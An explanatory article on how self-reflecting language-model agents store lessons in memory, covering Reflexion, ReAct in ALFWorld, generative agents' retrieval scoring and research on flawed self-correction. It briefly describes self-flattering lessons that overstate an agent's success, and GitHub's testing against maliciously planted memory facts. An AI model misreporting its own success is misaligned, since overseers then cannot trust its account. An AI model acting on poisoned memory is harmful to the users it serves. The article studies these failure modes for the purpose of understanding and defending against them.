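# Lessons that self-reflecting language-model agents write into their own memory

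## How a language-model agent writes lessons to itself

A language-model agent is a language model that sends a command to a tool or simulated environment, receives the result, and then sends the next command. Some agents also review their finished runs. The model writes down its conclusions, called lessons, and a program saves them for the model to read before a later run. This lets an agent improve with experience without further training, and people can read the lessons too. However, an agent can also carry a wrong conclusion from one run into the next. This line of work began with two designs from 2023: Reflexion, in which an agent writes lessons after failed attempts, and generative agents, simulated characters that infer general beliefs from a record of events. Most of the evidence on how such lessons go wrong dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from preprints, which are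 papers released before peer review.

The agents discussed here write lessons to themselves because running the model does not change its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what text it produces from a given input. When a task ends, the model retains nothing from it. Anything the agent learns must therefore be stored as text outside the model and returned in a later run through the context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next words. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes its method as reinforcement through language, with no update to the weights. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, defines memory as an external store that sits between the frozen knowledge in the weights and an environment that keeps changing.

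### ReAct and ALFWorld

Several of the studies start from the same basic agent, ReAct, whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting". In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) let a model with fixed weights produce two kinds of output, actions and thoughts. An action goes to the environment, which returns an observation. A thought is free text that goes only into the model's own context, so the environment returns nothing. At each step, the agent chooses from the union of A, the set of actions the environment accepts, and L, the set of all possible text. In a thought, the model might split the goal into parts, note which part it has finished, or guess that a lamp will probably be on a desk. Thoughts, actions and observations accumulate in the context. This record, called the trajectory, is the only memory a plain ReAct agent has during a single run.

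The test environment is ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (*ALFWorld*, 2020) built it by translating tasks from a three-dimensional house simulator into text games. The simulator has 120 rooms, and the tasks fall into six types: put an object somewhere, do the same with two objects, examine an object under a light, or clean, heat or cool an object and then put it somewhere. Researchers usually report results on 134 games set in rooms that don't appear in the training games. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) still uses the environment and gives its agent ten actions, including "go to", "take", "open" and "clean". A game opens with a list of the furniture in view and a statement of the task. The agent has to search for most objects, since it can't see inside a closed drawer.

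When an action fails or changes nothing in ALFWorld, the environment returns "Nothing happens", whether the agent misspelled the command or named an object that isn't there. This matters a great deal for lessons because the message doesn't show why the action failed. Shridhar and colleagues noticed that their own agent tended to repeat the same failed action because the message held no useful information.

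With Google's PaLM-540B, ReAct completed 71% of the 134 games using the best of six prompts. The best prompt with the same examples but no thoughts reached 45%. ReAct averaged 57% across its six prompts, so the choice of worked examples mattered too. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's results in ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to the alternation of thought and action or the content of the thoughts. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could hurt performance. If this explanation is right, text in the context can steer an agent for reasons that have little to do with how good the reasoning in that text is, which is a concern when the context is filled with the agent's own conclusions.

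### From a failed run to a stored lesson

In an invented game in the style of ALFWorld, an agent has to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. It opens two cabinets, finds a mug in the second, and puts it in the coffee machine. The environment confirms that the mug is in the machine, but the game does not end. The agent opens more cabinets, takes the mug out, puts it back, and reaches the limit of 30 actions. This single attempt at the task is called a trial, and the environment resets after it.

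An evaluator then decides whether the run succeeded. The evaluator may be the environment itself, a test, a fixed rule or another call to a language model. Here the environment reports only that the run failed. This kind of pass-or-fail verdict is called binary feedback. The program then gives the model the trajectory and the verdict and asks it to work out what went wrong. The model writes, "I never washed the mug. Next time I will clean it in the sink before I take it to the coffee machine." Both this step and the text it produces are called the reflection.

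The program saves the lesson and resets the game, which puts the dirty mug back in its cabinet. Before the second trial, the program adds the lesson to the context next to the task. This time the agent goes from the cabinet to the sink and then to the coffee machine, and completes the task. Its weights are the same as in the first trial, and only the context has changed. When a program has saved several hundred lessons, it needs a retrieval step to pick out a few, often those worded most like the new task.

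A short formula captures the bookkeeping:

M(t+1) = M(t) + r(t)

In the formula M(t+1) = M(t) + r(t), M(t) is the memory at the start of trial t, r(t) is the reflection the agent writes after that trial, and the plus sign means that the program appends the reflection to the memory. If M(0) is empty, then after three trials M(3) consists of r(0), r(1) and r(2). (The Reflexion paper, by Shinn and colleagues, uses r for the evaluator's score and sr for the reflection.) The formula never removes a reflection, so a wrong r(0) stays in M(3) unless the program drops old entries to save space.

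Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey, replaces the plus sign with a general update function that may also summarise, merge duplicates, resolve contradictions and delete. Du pairs it with an equation for the choice of action, here without its time indices:

a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

The action a depends on the current input x, the agent's goals g, and R(M, x), the part of memory that retrieval selects for that input. The symbol π stands for the model, whose weights are typically fixed. Together, the two equations describe a loop in which memory influences actions, actions produce the trajectory, and the next reflection draws on the trajectory.

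Old lessons can also influence new ones directly. In the design of Shinn and colleagues, the model that writes a reflection reads the existing memory along with the trajectory and the verdict. An old lesson can therefore distort a new one both by changing what happens in the run and by affecting how the model interprets it.

### Four ways a lesson can be wrong

The reflection about the unwashed mug was correct, but the model could have written several equally plausible ones from the same failed trajectory.

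It might have written "The coffee machine does not accept mugs." This is a false fact, a misstatement about the environment, and the trajectory contradicts it by showing that the mug went in. False facts can also concern the agent's own situation. Shinn and colleagues report that a common error in failed ALFWorld runs was for the agent to proceed as if it held an object that it had never picked up. Of the four kinds, a false fact is the easiest to catch, at least in principle, because a person or program can compare it with the record or check the environment.

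The model might instead have written "I failed because I wasted actions on the cabinets." If the agent did waste those actions but failed for another reason, the lesson names a false cause. Working out which step of a long run produced the outcome is an old problem in machine learning, known as the credit-assignment problem. Binary feedback makes it especially hard because the agent gets only one pass-or-fail result for thirty actions. The mug game is harder still because the agent failed by not taking a necessary action, and that action doesn't appear in the trajectory. To expose a false cause, a checker usually has to run the task again with the suspected cause changed, since reading the log more carefully may not settle the question.

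A lesson can also identify the right cause but apply too broadly. "Always wash an object before putting it anywhere" works for ALFWorld's cleaning tasks, but the other task types don't require a clean object, and the extra trip to the sink uses up actions. A lesson may also be accurate only for a limited time. Du points to software interfaces that change after an agent has stored a working way to call them, which turns an accurate note into bad advice. Luo and colleagues add that outdated knowledge often fails without any visible sign, since its wording remains as relevant to the task as before. A retrieval step that selects by similarity is therefore just as likely to select it.

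Finally, the model might have written "I placed the clean mug correctly, and this plan works." A self-flattering lesson credits the agent with more success or better judgement than the record supports. Such a lesson is hard to sustain when the environment determines whether a run succeeded, but it can go unnoticed when a language model judges its own run. If the run is counted as a success, the agent has no reason to look for a mistake, and the record of the run may enter the memory as an example to copy.

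A sentence can belong to more than one of these kinds. "Mugs never need washing, as my success shows" is both flattering to the agent and too general. Du's survey uses a coarser division, between false conclusions and over-general ones. The finer division is useful because the remedies differ: checking the record will show that the claim about the coffee machine is false, but not how far the rule about washing extends.

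### Why a stored error differs from an error made once

If the agent had no memory and forgot to wash the mug, the trial would fail, the environment would reset, and the mistake would not carry over. The next attempt might go better by chance alone, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. But if the agent wrongly stores "the coffee machine does not accept mugs" in memory, the mistake returns each time retrieval selects that line.

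The agent also gets the lesson back without the evidence for it. Luo and colleagues describe a stored reflection as an entry separate from the trajectory that produced it. They count this as an advantage, since a trajectory is long and full of irrelevant detail. But an agent in trial 40 that reads the line about the coffee machine does not have the observation from trial 0 that contradicts it, unless the program kept the old log and retrieves that too.

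Worse, a false lesson can stop the agent from collecting new evidence. Du calls this self-reinforcing error and gives the hypothetical example of an agent that concludes that a certain interface always returns an error with a certain parameter. The agent then avoids that call, so it never makes the one observation that would overturn the belief. The reasoning seems sound, but the risk is greater for lessons that forbid an action, because the agent doesn't test them by following them. When a false lesson recommends an action, the agent can discover the mistake by following it, provided that the evaluator notices the failure.

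In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of systems that keep information between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) also point out that old memories can wrongly take precedence over current conditions. A summary from months ago can override fresh observations because retrieval ranks it higher, and an agent can repeat a procedure that worked once in a situation where it no longer fits. Checking the current prompt for faults does not fix this because the fault is already in the stored memory. Du expects the harm to grow with the agent's lifetime, because a wrong reflection does little harm in a short-lived agent but might affect thousands of decisions over weeks of operation.

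These arguments from surveys show how a stored error could spread, not how often it does. There is also evidence that memory helps agents. Du cites MemoryArena, a 2026 benchmark of linked tasks, on which task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when a model that relied only on a long context replaced an agent with active memory. That result concerns memory in general, of which self-written lessons are only a part, but it explains why developers accept the risk. One partial remedy in Du's survey is to make the agent cite specific episodes for every reflection. A human reviewer can then trace the claim, although the agent may pick unrepresentative episodes.

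### Notes in deployed agents

Commercial coding agents in 2026 keep such notes. According to Anthropic's documentation, each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context, and Claude writes itself "auto memory" notes based on the user's corrections and preferences, so the user often acts as the evaluator. The notes load as context at the start of each conversation, but nothing enforces them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has memory off by default. Once a user turns it on, Codex waits until a conversation is idle, then writes local files of preferences, project conventions and known pitfalls in the background and adds them to later sessions, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. OpenAI advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in separate documents. GitHub's Copilot agents have more checks built in. They store facts about a repository with citations to the supporting code, and compare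 those citations with the current branch before using a fact, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory* documentation. The facts expire after 28 days (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). In an engineering post, GitHub (2026) named outdated, incorrect and maliciously planted memories as its biggest concern, and its engineers tested the system by seeding repositories with facts that contradicted the code. Checking citations is a good way to catch false facts about code, but there may be no line of code that could confirm a note about why a build failed or how widely a workaround applies.

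## Reflexion: lessons written after failed attempts

Reflexion follows the same loop as the mug game, and the agent uses each lesson only on the task that produced it. This makes it fairly easy to compare what the agent wrote with what it did next.

### The algorithm

Shinn and colleagues divide the work among an actor (the agent itself), an evaluator and a self-reflection model.

1. The actor attempts the task, and the program records the trajectory.
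2. The evaluator turns the trajectory into a score, which in most of the experiments is just pass or fail.
3. If the score is a pass, the loop ends.
4. If the score is a fail, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the reflections already in memory, and writes a new reflection.
5. The program adds the reflection to memory, resets the environment and starts the next trial with the memory in the actor's context.

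The program keeps only the latest Ω reflections, where Ω is three for ALFWorld and question answering and one for programming. In the earlier formula, M(t+1) consists of the last Ω entries of M(t) + r(t). Shinn and colleagues set this limit because the models of 2023 could take in little text at once, but it also limits the damage from a false lesson. With Ω = 3, the program drops a false lesson after adding three newer reflections, unless the self-reflection model has copied its content into one of them.

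The evaluator has different information in each experiment, which affects how far the results can be trusted. ALFWorld signals only that a task is complete, so the program also ends a trial when the agent has repeated the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or has taken more than 30 actions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the program reports whether the agent's answer matches the correct one. For programming, the agent writes its own unit tests, which are short checks that run a function on a given input and compare the output with an expected value. It keeps at most six tests, and the results determine whether it reflects and tries again.

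### The results of 2023

Using GPT-3, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 trials. A comparison agent that had the same resets but wrote no reflections stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials and finished 22 percentage points behind. Both agents could try again, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gap.

Shinn and colleagues describe two ways the memory helped. Sometimes the agent identified an early mistake in a long run and planned around it. It also used its memory to search rooms with many drawers and shelves more thoroughly over several trials. The second use needs hardly any diagnosis, because a note that the first four drawers are empty saves time even if the agent doesn't know why it failed.

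On 100 HotpotQA questions, Reflexion improved accuracy by 20 points. Agents that retried without reflections never solved a question they had failed the first time, even with some randomness in their output. A further experiment tested whether the written reflection added anything to the raw record. The agent received the relevant Wikipedia passages, so it only had to reason, and it could reread its most recent trajectory. Adding a reflection raised accuracy by another 8 points. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the written lesson itself is useful, although the gain amounts to only eight questions.

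Reflexion's best-known result is on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, where GPT-4 scored 91% with Reflexion and 80% without it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues later pointed out in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that the Reflexion evaluation had left out the three problems that come without example tests. On 40 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode, the number solved rose from three (7.5%) to six (15%). StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues concluded that useful self-correction appears only in stronger models.

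### A wrong cause and a useful fact: the desk lamp

Shinn and colleagues present two trials of one ALFWorld task as an example of successful reflection. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a room with two desks, six drawers, six shelves and a few other places to look.

In the first trial, the agent searches the drawers and then goes to desk 1, where the environment lists a lamp and a mug. It takes the mug. It now only has to switch on the lamp at desk 1, but it writes that it needs to find a lamp and tries to go to desk 1. The environment returns "Nothing happens", presumably because the agent is already there. The agent then moves to desk 2, which has no lamp, writes that it has found the lamp, and tries twice to use it. Nothing happens either time, and the trial fails.

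In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there first, then look for the mug.

In the second trial, the agent completes the task in three actions. It goes to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp. It takes the mug first, as before, and its written plan still puts the mug before the lamp.

On this reading of the transcript, the reflection contained a true fact and a wrong explanation of the failure. The order of search can't explain the failure, since the same order worked in the second trial. The agent failed because it left the desk that had the lamp and then acted as if the lamp were on the other desk. The stored location fixed this because the agent used it to go to the right desk at the start.

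In their caption, Shinn and colleagues instead attribute the failure to inefficient planning and credit the agent with recognising that it should have looked for the lamp first. Their interpretation has some merit, because an agent that looked for the lamp first would also have ended up at desk 1, so the advice would have done no harm in this room. One pair of trials can't fully separate the effects of the two parts of the reflection, because the second trial also skipped the drawers and the model's output varies by chance. A better test would repeat the second trial many times, with only the lamp's location in memory in some runs and only the advice about order in others.

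The reflection in a HotpotQA example from the same paper is harder to defend. The question asks which role an actor from the television film *Grown-Ups* was best known for in the comedy series *'Allo 'Allo!*. In the first trial, the agent finds the cast list, which includes Sam Kelly. It then searches for Gorden Kaye, who starred in the series but isn't on the list, and answers with Kaye's role, which the evaluator marks as incorrect. In the printed reflection, the agent writes that it should have searched for Gorden Kaye, the same search that produced the wrong answer. It also calls Kaye a character, though he was an actor. In the successful trial, the agent doesn't follow this advice. It searches for Sam Kelly and gets the right role.

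In both examples the second trial succeeded, so someone who checked only that result would count both reflections as better lessons than they were. The damage is limited here because Reflexion discards its lessons when the task ends. If a program kept "look for the lamp before the object" for use in other rooms, it would be reusing a lesson based on a false cause, and the location that had actually helped would be useless there.

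A wrong diagnosis isn't always this harmless. *BenchTrace*, a benchmark from 2026, divides reflection into three steps: noticing that something failed, finding the step where it failed, and explaining why. Agents that got all three right avoided the failure significantly more often. Nearly every agent noticed the failure, so noticing it did not predict whether an agent would avoid it later. Agents that found the right step without the right explanation avoided the failure less often, and *BenchTrace* suggests that this is because such a reflection gives no usable guidance and may mislead. These are correlations, but they are a reason not to generalise from the lucky outcome with the desk lamp.

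### Lessons from faulty tests

An agent that writes its own tests can misjudge whether it failed. Shinn and colleagues measured this on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. They used the original Python versions and translations into Rust, with the Rust version of HumanEval limited to its 50 hardest problems.

| Problems | GPT-4 alone | Reflexion | Wrong, among solutions that passed the agent's tests | Right, among solutions that failed the agent's tests |
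|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

The last two columns are conditional rates with different denominators. On MBPP Python, 16% of the solutions that passed the agent's tests were wrong, and most of the solutions that failed them (59%) were right.

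After a failed test, the self-reflection model receives the program and the test result and has to explain the mistake. In more than half of these cases on MBPP Python, the program was correct and the test was wrong. If the model then explains a bug in the program, it writes a false lesson because the evaluator gave it a wrong result, even if it reasons carefully from that result.

Shinn and colleagues consider a false failure, where a correct program fails a test, less serious than a false pass. The agent may work out that the test is wrong and leave its program alone, whereas after a false pass it submits a wrong program and the loop ends. Results on HumanEval Python partly support this, since Reflexion gained 11 points even though 40% of the rejected programs were right.

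The Reflexion paper also uses false passes to explain why Reflexion scored three points lower than GPT-4 alone on MBPP Python, but they can't be the whole explanation. A wrong program that passes its tests would have been just as wrong if GPT-4 had submitted it after a single attempt. False passes can therefore keep Reflexion from improving on the single attempt, but it does worse only if the agent turns right programs into wrong ones. Because the agent rewrites a program only after a failed test, the lower score suggests that false failures, where right programs fail their tests, did real damage, unless the difference was only chance variation between the runs.

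An experiment on the 50 hardest Rust problems measured the effects of tests and written reflections separately. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of the problems, and the full method solved 68%. With reflections but no tests, the score fell to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when a program was right and kept editing until it broke working code. With tests but no written reflections, the score was 60%, the same as for GPT-4 alone. The tests caught errors, but the agent's corrections didn't address them.

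Both parts therefore seem necessary, at least for these problems. The differences are small, though, with 26, 30 and 34 of the 50 problems solved. The drop to 52% is still informative about the agent's judgement, because reflection made the results worse when nothing outside the model could confirm that a program worked.

### The failure on WebShop

Reflexion didn't work on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues ran it on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. The agent did not do significantly better than plain ReAct, and the reflections it wrote after failed attempts were not helpful.

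Shinn and colleagues argue that WebShop requires more varied exploration than the agent could manage. In ALFWorld, the agent can see from its observations which objects and places it can try next. In HotpotQA, a rough search query often leads to a useful article. But a shop's search engine handles ambiguous wording badly, so the agent may need a quite different query to find the right product, and a reflection on the failed query may not suggest one. They describe the agent as stuck in a local optimum, where small corrections to a poor plan don't lead to a good one.

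A reflection might even make this problem worse, because it draws the agent's attention to the failed plan. The experiment doesn't show whether that happened.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

The most influential objection to Reflexion concerns how the agent learns that its answer was wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argue that the reported gains on reasoning tasks depended on "oracle labels", the correct answers, which the program used to decide when to stop. Someone who already had those answers would have little reason to ask the model.

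They tested this by having models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again, for up to two rounds. With oracle labels, the program stopped as soon as the answer was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59% on the HotpotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues had used. Without the labels, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, and its accuracy stayed at 49% after one round and fell to 43% after two.

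Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with labels and fell to 89% after two rounds without them. The difference was largest for GPT-3.5 on a multiple-choice test of common sense, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with labels and fell to 38.1% after one round without them. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably judge their own reasoning. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues left HotpotQA out of this analysis of changed answers because they considered 100 questions too few.

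In an example from the Reflexion paper, the evaluator's label reveals the answer. The question is whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The agent answers Doherty, and the evaluator marks this as incorrect, which is enough to identify Craig as the right answer without any reflection. In its reflection, the agent attributes the failure to a mix-up between past and current membership, but nothing in the transcript supports this. In the next trial, it counts seven bands for each musician and then answers Craig.

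The objection applies to Reflexion's HotpotQA experiments, where the evaluator had the answers. In the programming experiments, by contrast, the agent wrote and ran its own tests, and in ALFWorld, the program used a fixed rule along with the environment's signal that the task was complete. Huang and colleagues accept that such outside feedback is useful, and they give unit tests and error messages as good examples. The Rust experiment by Shinn and colleagues also suggests that this feedback helps, since reflection without tests lowered the score.

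Even on HotpotQA, the labels can't explain all of the improvement, because the comparison agents also used them to decide which questions to retry and didn't improve. But those agents retried without knowing their previous answers, so they could easily repeat the same wrong answer. To measure what a reflection adds, a study needs an agent that knows its answer was wrong but has no reflection to read.

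In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and let them retry the ones they got wrong. GPT-4 scored 78.6% at first. Its overall score rose to 82.7% when it retried knowing only that its answer was wrong, to 84.0% when it also had general advice it had written to itself, and to 87.6% when it had its own explanation of the error. Retrying without any explanation therefore gave GPT-4 almost half the gain it got with one. Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better with an explanation (81.2%) than by simply retrying (81.3%).

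Even the gain for GPT-4 is hard to interpret, because the models saw the correct answer when they wrote their reflections. Renze and Guven removed the answer from the reflections, but they acknowledge that the explanations still hinted at it. An agent that doesn't know the correct answer would find it harder to explain its failure. The scores also couldn't fall, because the models only retried questions they had answered incorrectly.

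A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work that showed successful self-correction in general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, and large-scale additional training could also make it possible. Others disagree that models need this help, as the title of *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) indicates. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) still describes the reliability of unaided self-correction as contested. Its experiments suggest that on tasks with objective answers, a model that revises without new information is in effect generating the answer again.

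If that is right, a lesson written without outside feedback may be no more reliable than another guess. Saving it to memory makes it available to later attempts but does not make it more reliable.

### Reflection against plain retry, and the models of 2026

A related objection is that trying again can work as well as reflecting. Kapoor and colleagues compared Reflexion and two other elaborate agents with simple methods on HumanEval. One simple method ran GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more random output each time, until its program passed the example tests. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent, and Reflexion cost over 50% more to run than this method. They concluded that it was still unclear how much reflection helps with writing code, and that it might be more useful on harder problems.

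In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison with newer models. They tested Reflexion against an agent that retried without memory, on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks. Both agents shared a first trial and had up to six in total. The table gives the share of tasks each solved.

| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
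|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

On both sets of tasks, Reflexion did better than no memory with two of the models and seems to have done slightly worse with the third, GLM-4.7-FlashX. Its largest gain was 16 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 25), with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop. The 2023 agent had made no progress there, and this gain shows that its failure wasn't a permanent limit of the method. All three models are light, so these results don't show how Reflexion would perform with the strongest models of 2026.

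One pair of WebShop runs shows how a reflection can hinder an agent. After the same failed first trial, the agent without memory tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. The Reflexion agent carried forward its account of the failure and still hadn't succeeded after six attempts.

Bai and colleagues then returned to ALFWorld and HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, to separate the effect of writing a reflection from the effect of reading it. The agent still wrote a reflection after each failure, but the program hid its reflections with a fixed probability before each new trial. On HotpotQA, the agent that never saw a reflection improved from 36% to 50% over five trials, while the agent that always saw them ended at 49%. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, agents without reflections recovered no failed questions. Either those agents were unusually repetitive, or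 GPT-4o-mini varies its attempts more.

On ALFWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections reached 76.1% by the third trial and then stopped improving. Without reflections, the agent reached 74.6%. The best result, 81.3%, came from hiding the reflections a quarter of the time. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The first two agents differed more in which tasks they solved. The one that always saw its reflections solved 15 tasks that the one without them missed, and missed 13 that the other solved.

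Even a reflection that names the wrong cause may help, just by getting the agent to do something different. In the ALFWorld action logs, the agent exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions in 37.6% of the later trials when the reflections were hidden, but in only 10.9% when it could read them. An exact repeat never succeeded. This explanation fits the desk-lamp case reasonably well. However, most of the changed sequences also failed, and Bai and colleagues caution that these figures don't establish cause and effect.

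Reflexion looks better against weaker baselines. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) reports 98.0% for Reflexion and 72.7% for plain ReAct on ALFWorld with Gemma-4-31B. Researchers also still use Reflexion as a baseline, sometimes with stricter instructions for the reflection. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reflects on a failed attempt at a physics puzzle and must give a specific reason for the failure, citing coordinates, distances or points of contact from the record. This makes the stated facts easier to check, though a model can cite correct coordinates and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

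Bai and colleagues propose a different remedy. Their agent lists several possible plans and divides the remaining trials among them, instead of writing one account of the failure. In one WebShop task, the agent had selected the right shade of a foundation, but the purchase failed. With five trials left, it assigned three to finding a different product, two to checking the options of the current one, and none to repeating the same purchase. It kept the correct shade in its next attempt and succeeded with another product. This method did better than plain retry in all six combinations of model and task set, although the gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance. On WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano, it beat Reflexion by only one point.

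## Generative agents: higher-level beliefs drawn from a record of events

In Reflexion, an agent writes a lesson because it has failed, and the program discards the lesson when the task ends. Generative agents are simulated characters who work, eat and talk to their neighbours, with no task to fail. Every so often, the program has the model draw general conclusions from a character's recent experience. These conclusions stay in memory indefinitely, and no evaluator marks them right or wrong. Many concern people, such as what a character named Klaus cares about or how he gets on with another character, Maria.

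Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 of these characters in Smallville, a small town in the style of the video game The Sims. They ran the simulation for two days of game time, using the model behind ChatGPT. Each agent starts with a paragraph of description, which the program splits into separate memories. John Lin's paragraph says that he keeps a pharmacy, loves his family and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. Each agent starts with some beliefs that the designers wrote, and the model adds others as the simulation runs.

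### The memory stream and the retrieval score

Everything an agent perceives goes into its memory stream, a list of short sentences, each stored with the times it was created and last retrieved. An entry can describe the agent's own action, another agent's action or the state of an object ("The refrigerator is empty"). The agent's plans and reflections go into the same list. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, a 2026 paper on agent memory, describes the stream as an append-only log, meaning the program adds entries but does not rewrite old ones.

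The full stream is too long for the model's context. When Park and colleagues gave the model a summary of all Isabella's experiences and asked what she was passionate about, it gave an uninformative answer about collaborations, projects and keeping the cafe clean. So the program scores each entry in three ways and retrieves a selection.

Recency is 0.995 to the power h, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the entry. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns once, when the entry is created, in answer to a prompt about how poignant the memory is. For example, cleaning a room gets 2 and asking a crush out on a date gets 8. For relevance, the model converts the entry and the current query into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the program measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

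The program then rescales each of these to run from 0 to 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The retrieval score is the sum of the three scaled values:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The general formula has a weight for each term, but Park and colleagues set all the weights to 1, so the highest possible score is 3. The program fills the available context with the top-ranked entries.

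None of the three terms measures whether an entry is true. Importance comes closest to a judgement of quality, but it rates poignancy, so a mistaken belief about a friend's feelings could easily score higher than an accurate note about the refrigerator.

Suppose the program has to determine whether Klaus, a student, will work on his research paper this afternoon, and his stream has only four entries. The importance and relevance values are invented, and each arrow points from the original value to the scaled one.

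| Entry | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus is dedicated to his research (a belief) | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.85 → 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Klaus put his paper away and went home early | 20 | 0.905 → 0.57 | 4 → 0.43 | 0.85 → 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Klaus is eating lunch at Hobbs Cafe | 4 | 0.980 → 0.93 | 2 → 0.14 | 0.60 → 0.00 | 1.07 |
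| A desk at the library is unoccupied | 48 | 0.786 → 0.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.70 → 0.40 | 0.40 |

The belief ranks first by a wide margin. But if the program had last retrieved it 48 hours ago instead of one hour ago, its recency would be 0.786, which scales to 0, and its score would drop to 2.00. The lunch would then have the highest recency, which would raise the early departure's scaled recency to 0.61 and its total score to 2.04. The early departure, which counts against the belief, would rank above it only because the program had retrieved the belief less recently.

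Rescaling magnifies the effect of recency, even though the recency score decays by only half a percent an hour. In a stream whose stalest entry is 48 hours old, scores between 0.786 and 0.995 are stretched to fill the range from 0 to 1. The difference in recency between the freshest and stalest memories then counts as much as the difference in importance between the most and least important ones.

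Retrieving a belief also resets its recency score. If the program retrieves a belief every hour, the score never falls below 0.995, however old the belief is, and the high score makes another retrieval more likely. This could entrench a belief regardless of its accuracy, though that is an inference from the formula and not a finding of Park and colleagues. New evidence against the belief also starts with a high recency score, so the belief gains an advantage only if later queries keep matching it and not the evidence. A broadly worded belief probably has that advantage, since it is relevant to more queries than any single event is. Even so, a real context has room for many entries, so the model would often see both the belief and the evidence.

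### From observations to a belief about oneself

Park and colleagues added reflection because agents with only observations in memory generalised badly. When a user asked one such agent, Klaus, which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang because he encountered him most often. Wolfgang was a dormitory neighbour he only ever met in passing. With reflections in memory, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

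The program adds up the importance scores of recent events and starts a reflection when the total passes 150. That takes 76 events with a score of 2, or 19 with a score of 8, so agents reflect more often on an eventful day. In practice they reflected two or three times a day.

The model first reads the 100 latest entries and proposes the three most salient general questions that can be answered from them, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about or what his relationship with Maria is. The program uses each question as a retrieval query, which can also return older entries and earlier reflections. The model then reads the results as a numbered list and writes five insights, each followed by the numbers of the entries that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The program stores this insight in the stream with pointers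 to the cited entries.

Feng, Feng and Qin (2023), in *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents*, describe both steps as summarisation. In their account, the three questions are an extremely short summary of 100 entries, and the insights are a summary with citations. This fits the mechanics, but a summary should not go beyond its source, and the prompt explicitly calls for inferences. The questions can also contain assumptions. "What topic is Klaus passionate about?" assumes that he is passionate about something, and a model that has to answer it will probably name a topic even if the entries only show a student doing coursework.

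Reflections go into the same stream as observations, so later reflections can build on earlier ones, forming a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract beliefs above them. In Park and colleagues' examples, the wording changes further up the tree. One observation is that Klaus is reading a book on gentrification. The second statement in the numbered list is that he *enjoys* reading such a book, which Park and colleagues identify as an earlier reflection, not an observation. This statement is part of the evidence cited for the insight that he is dedicated to his research. The belief at the top of the tree is that he is highly dedicated to it.

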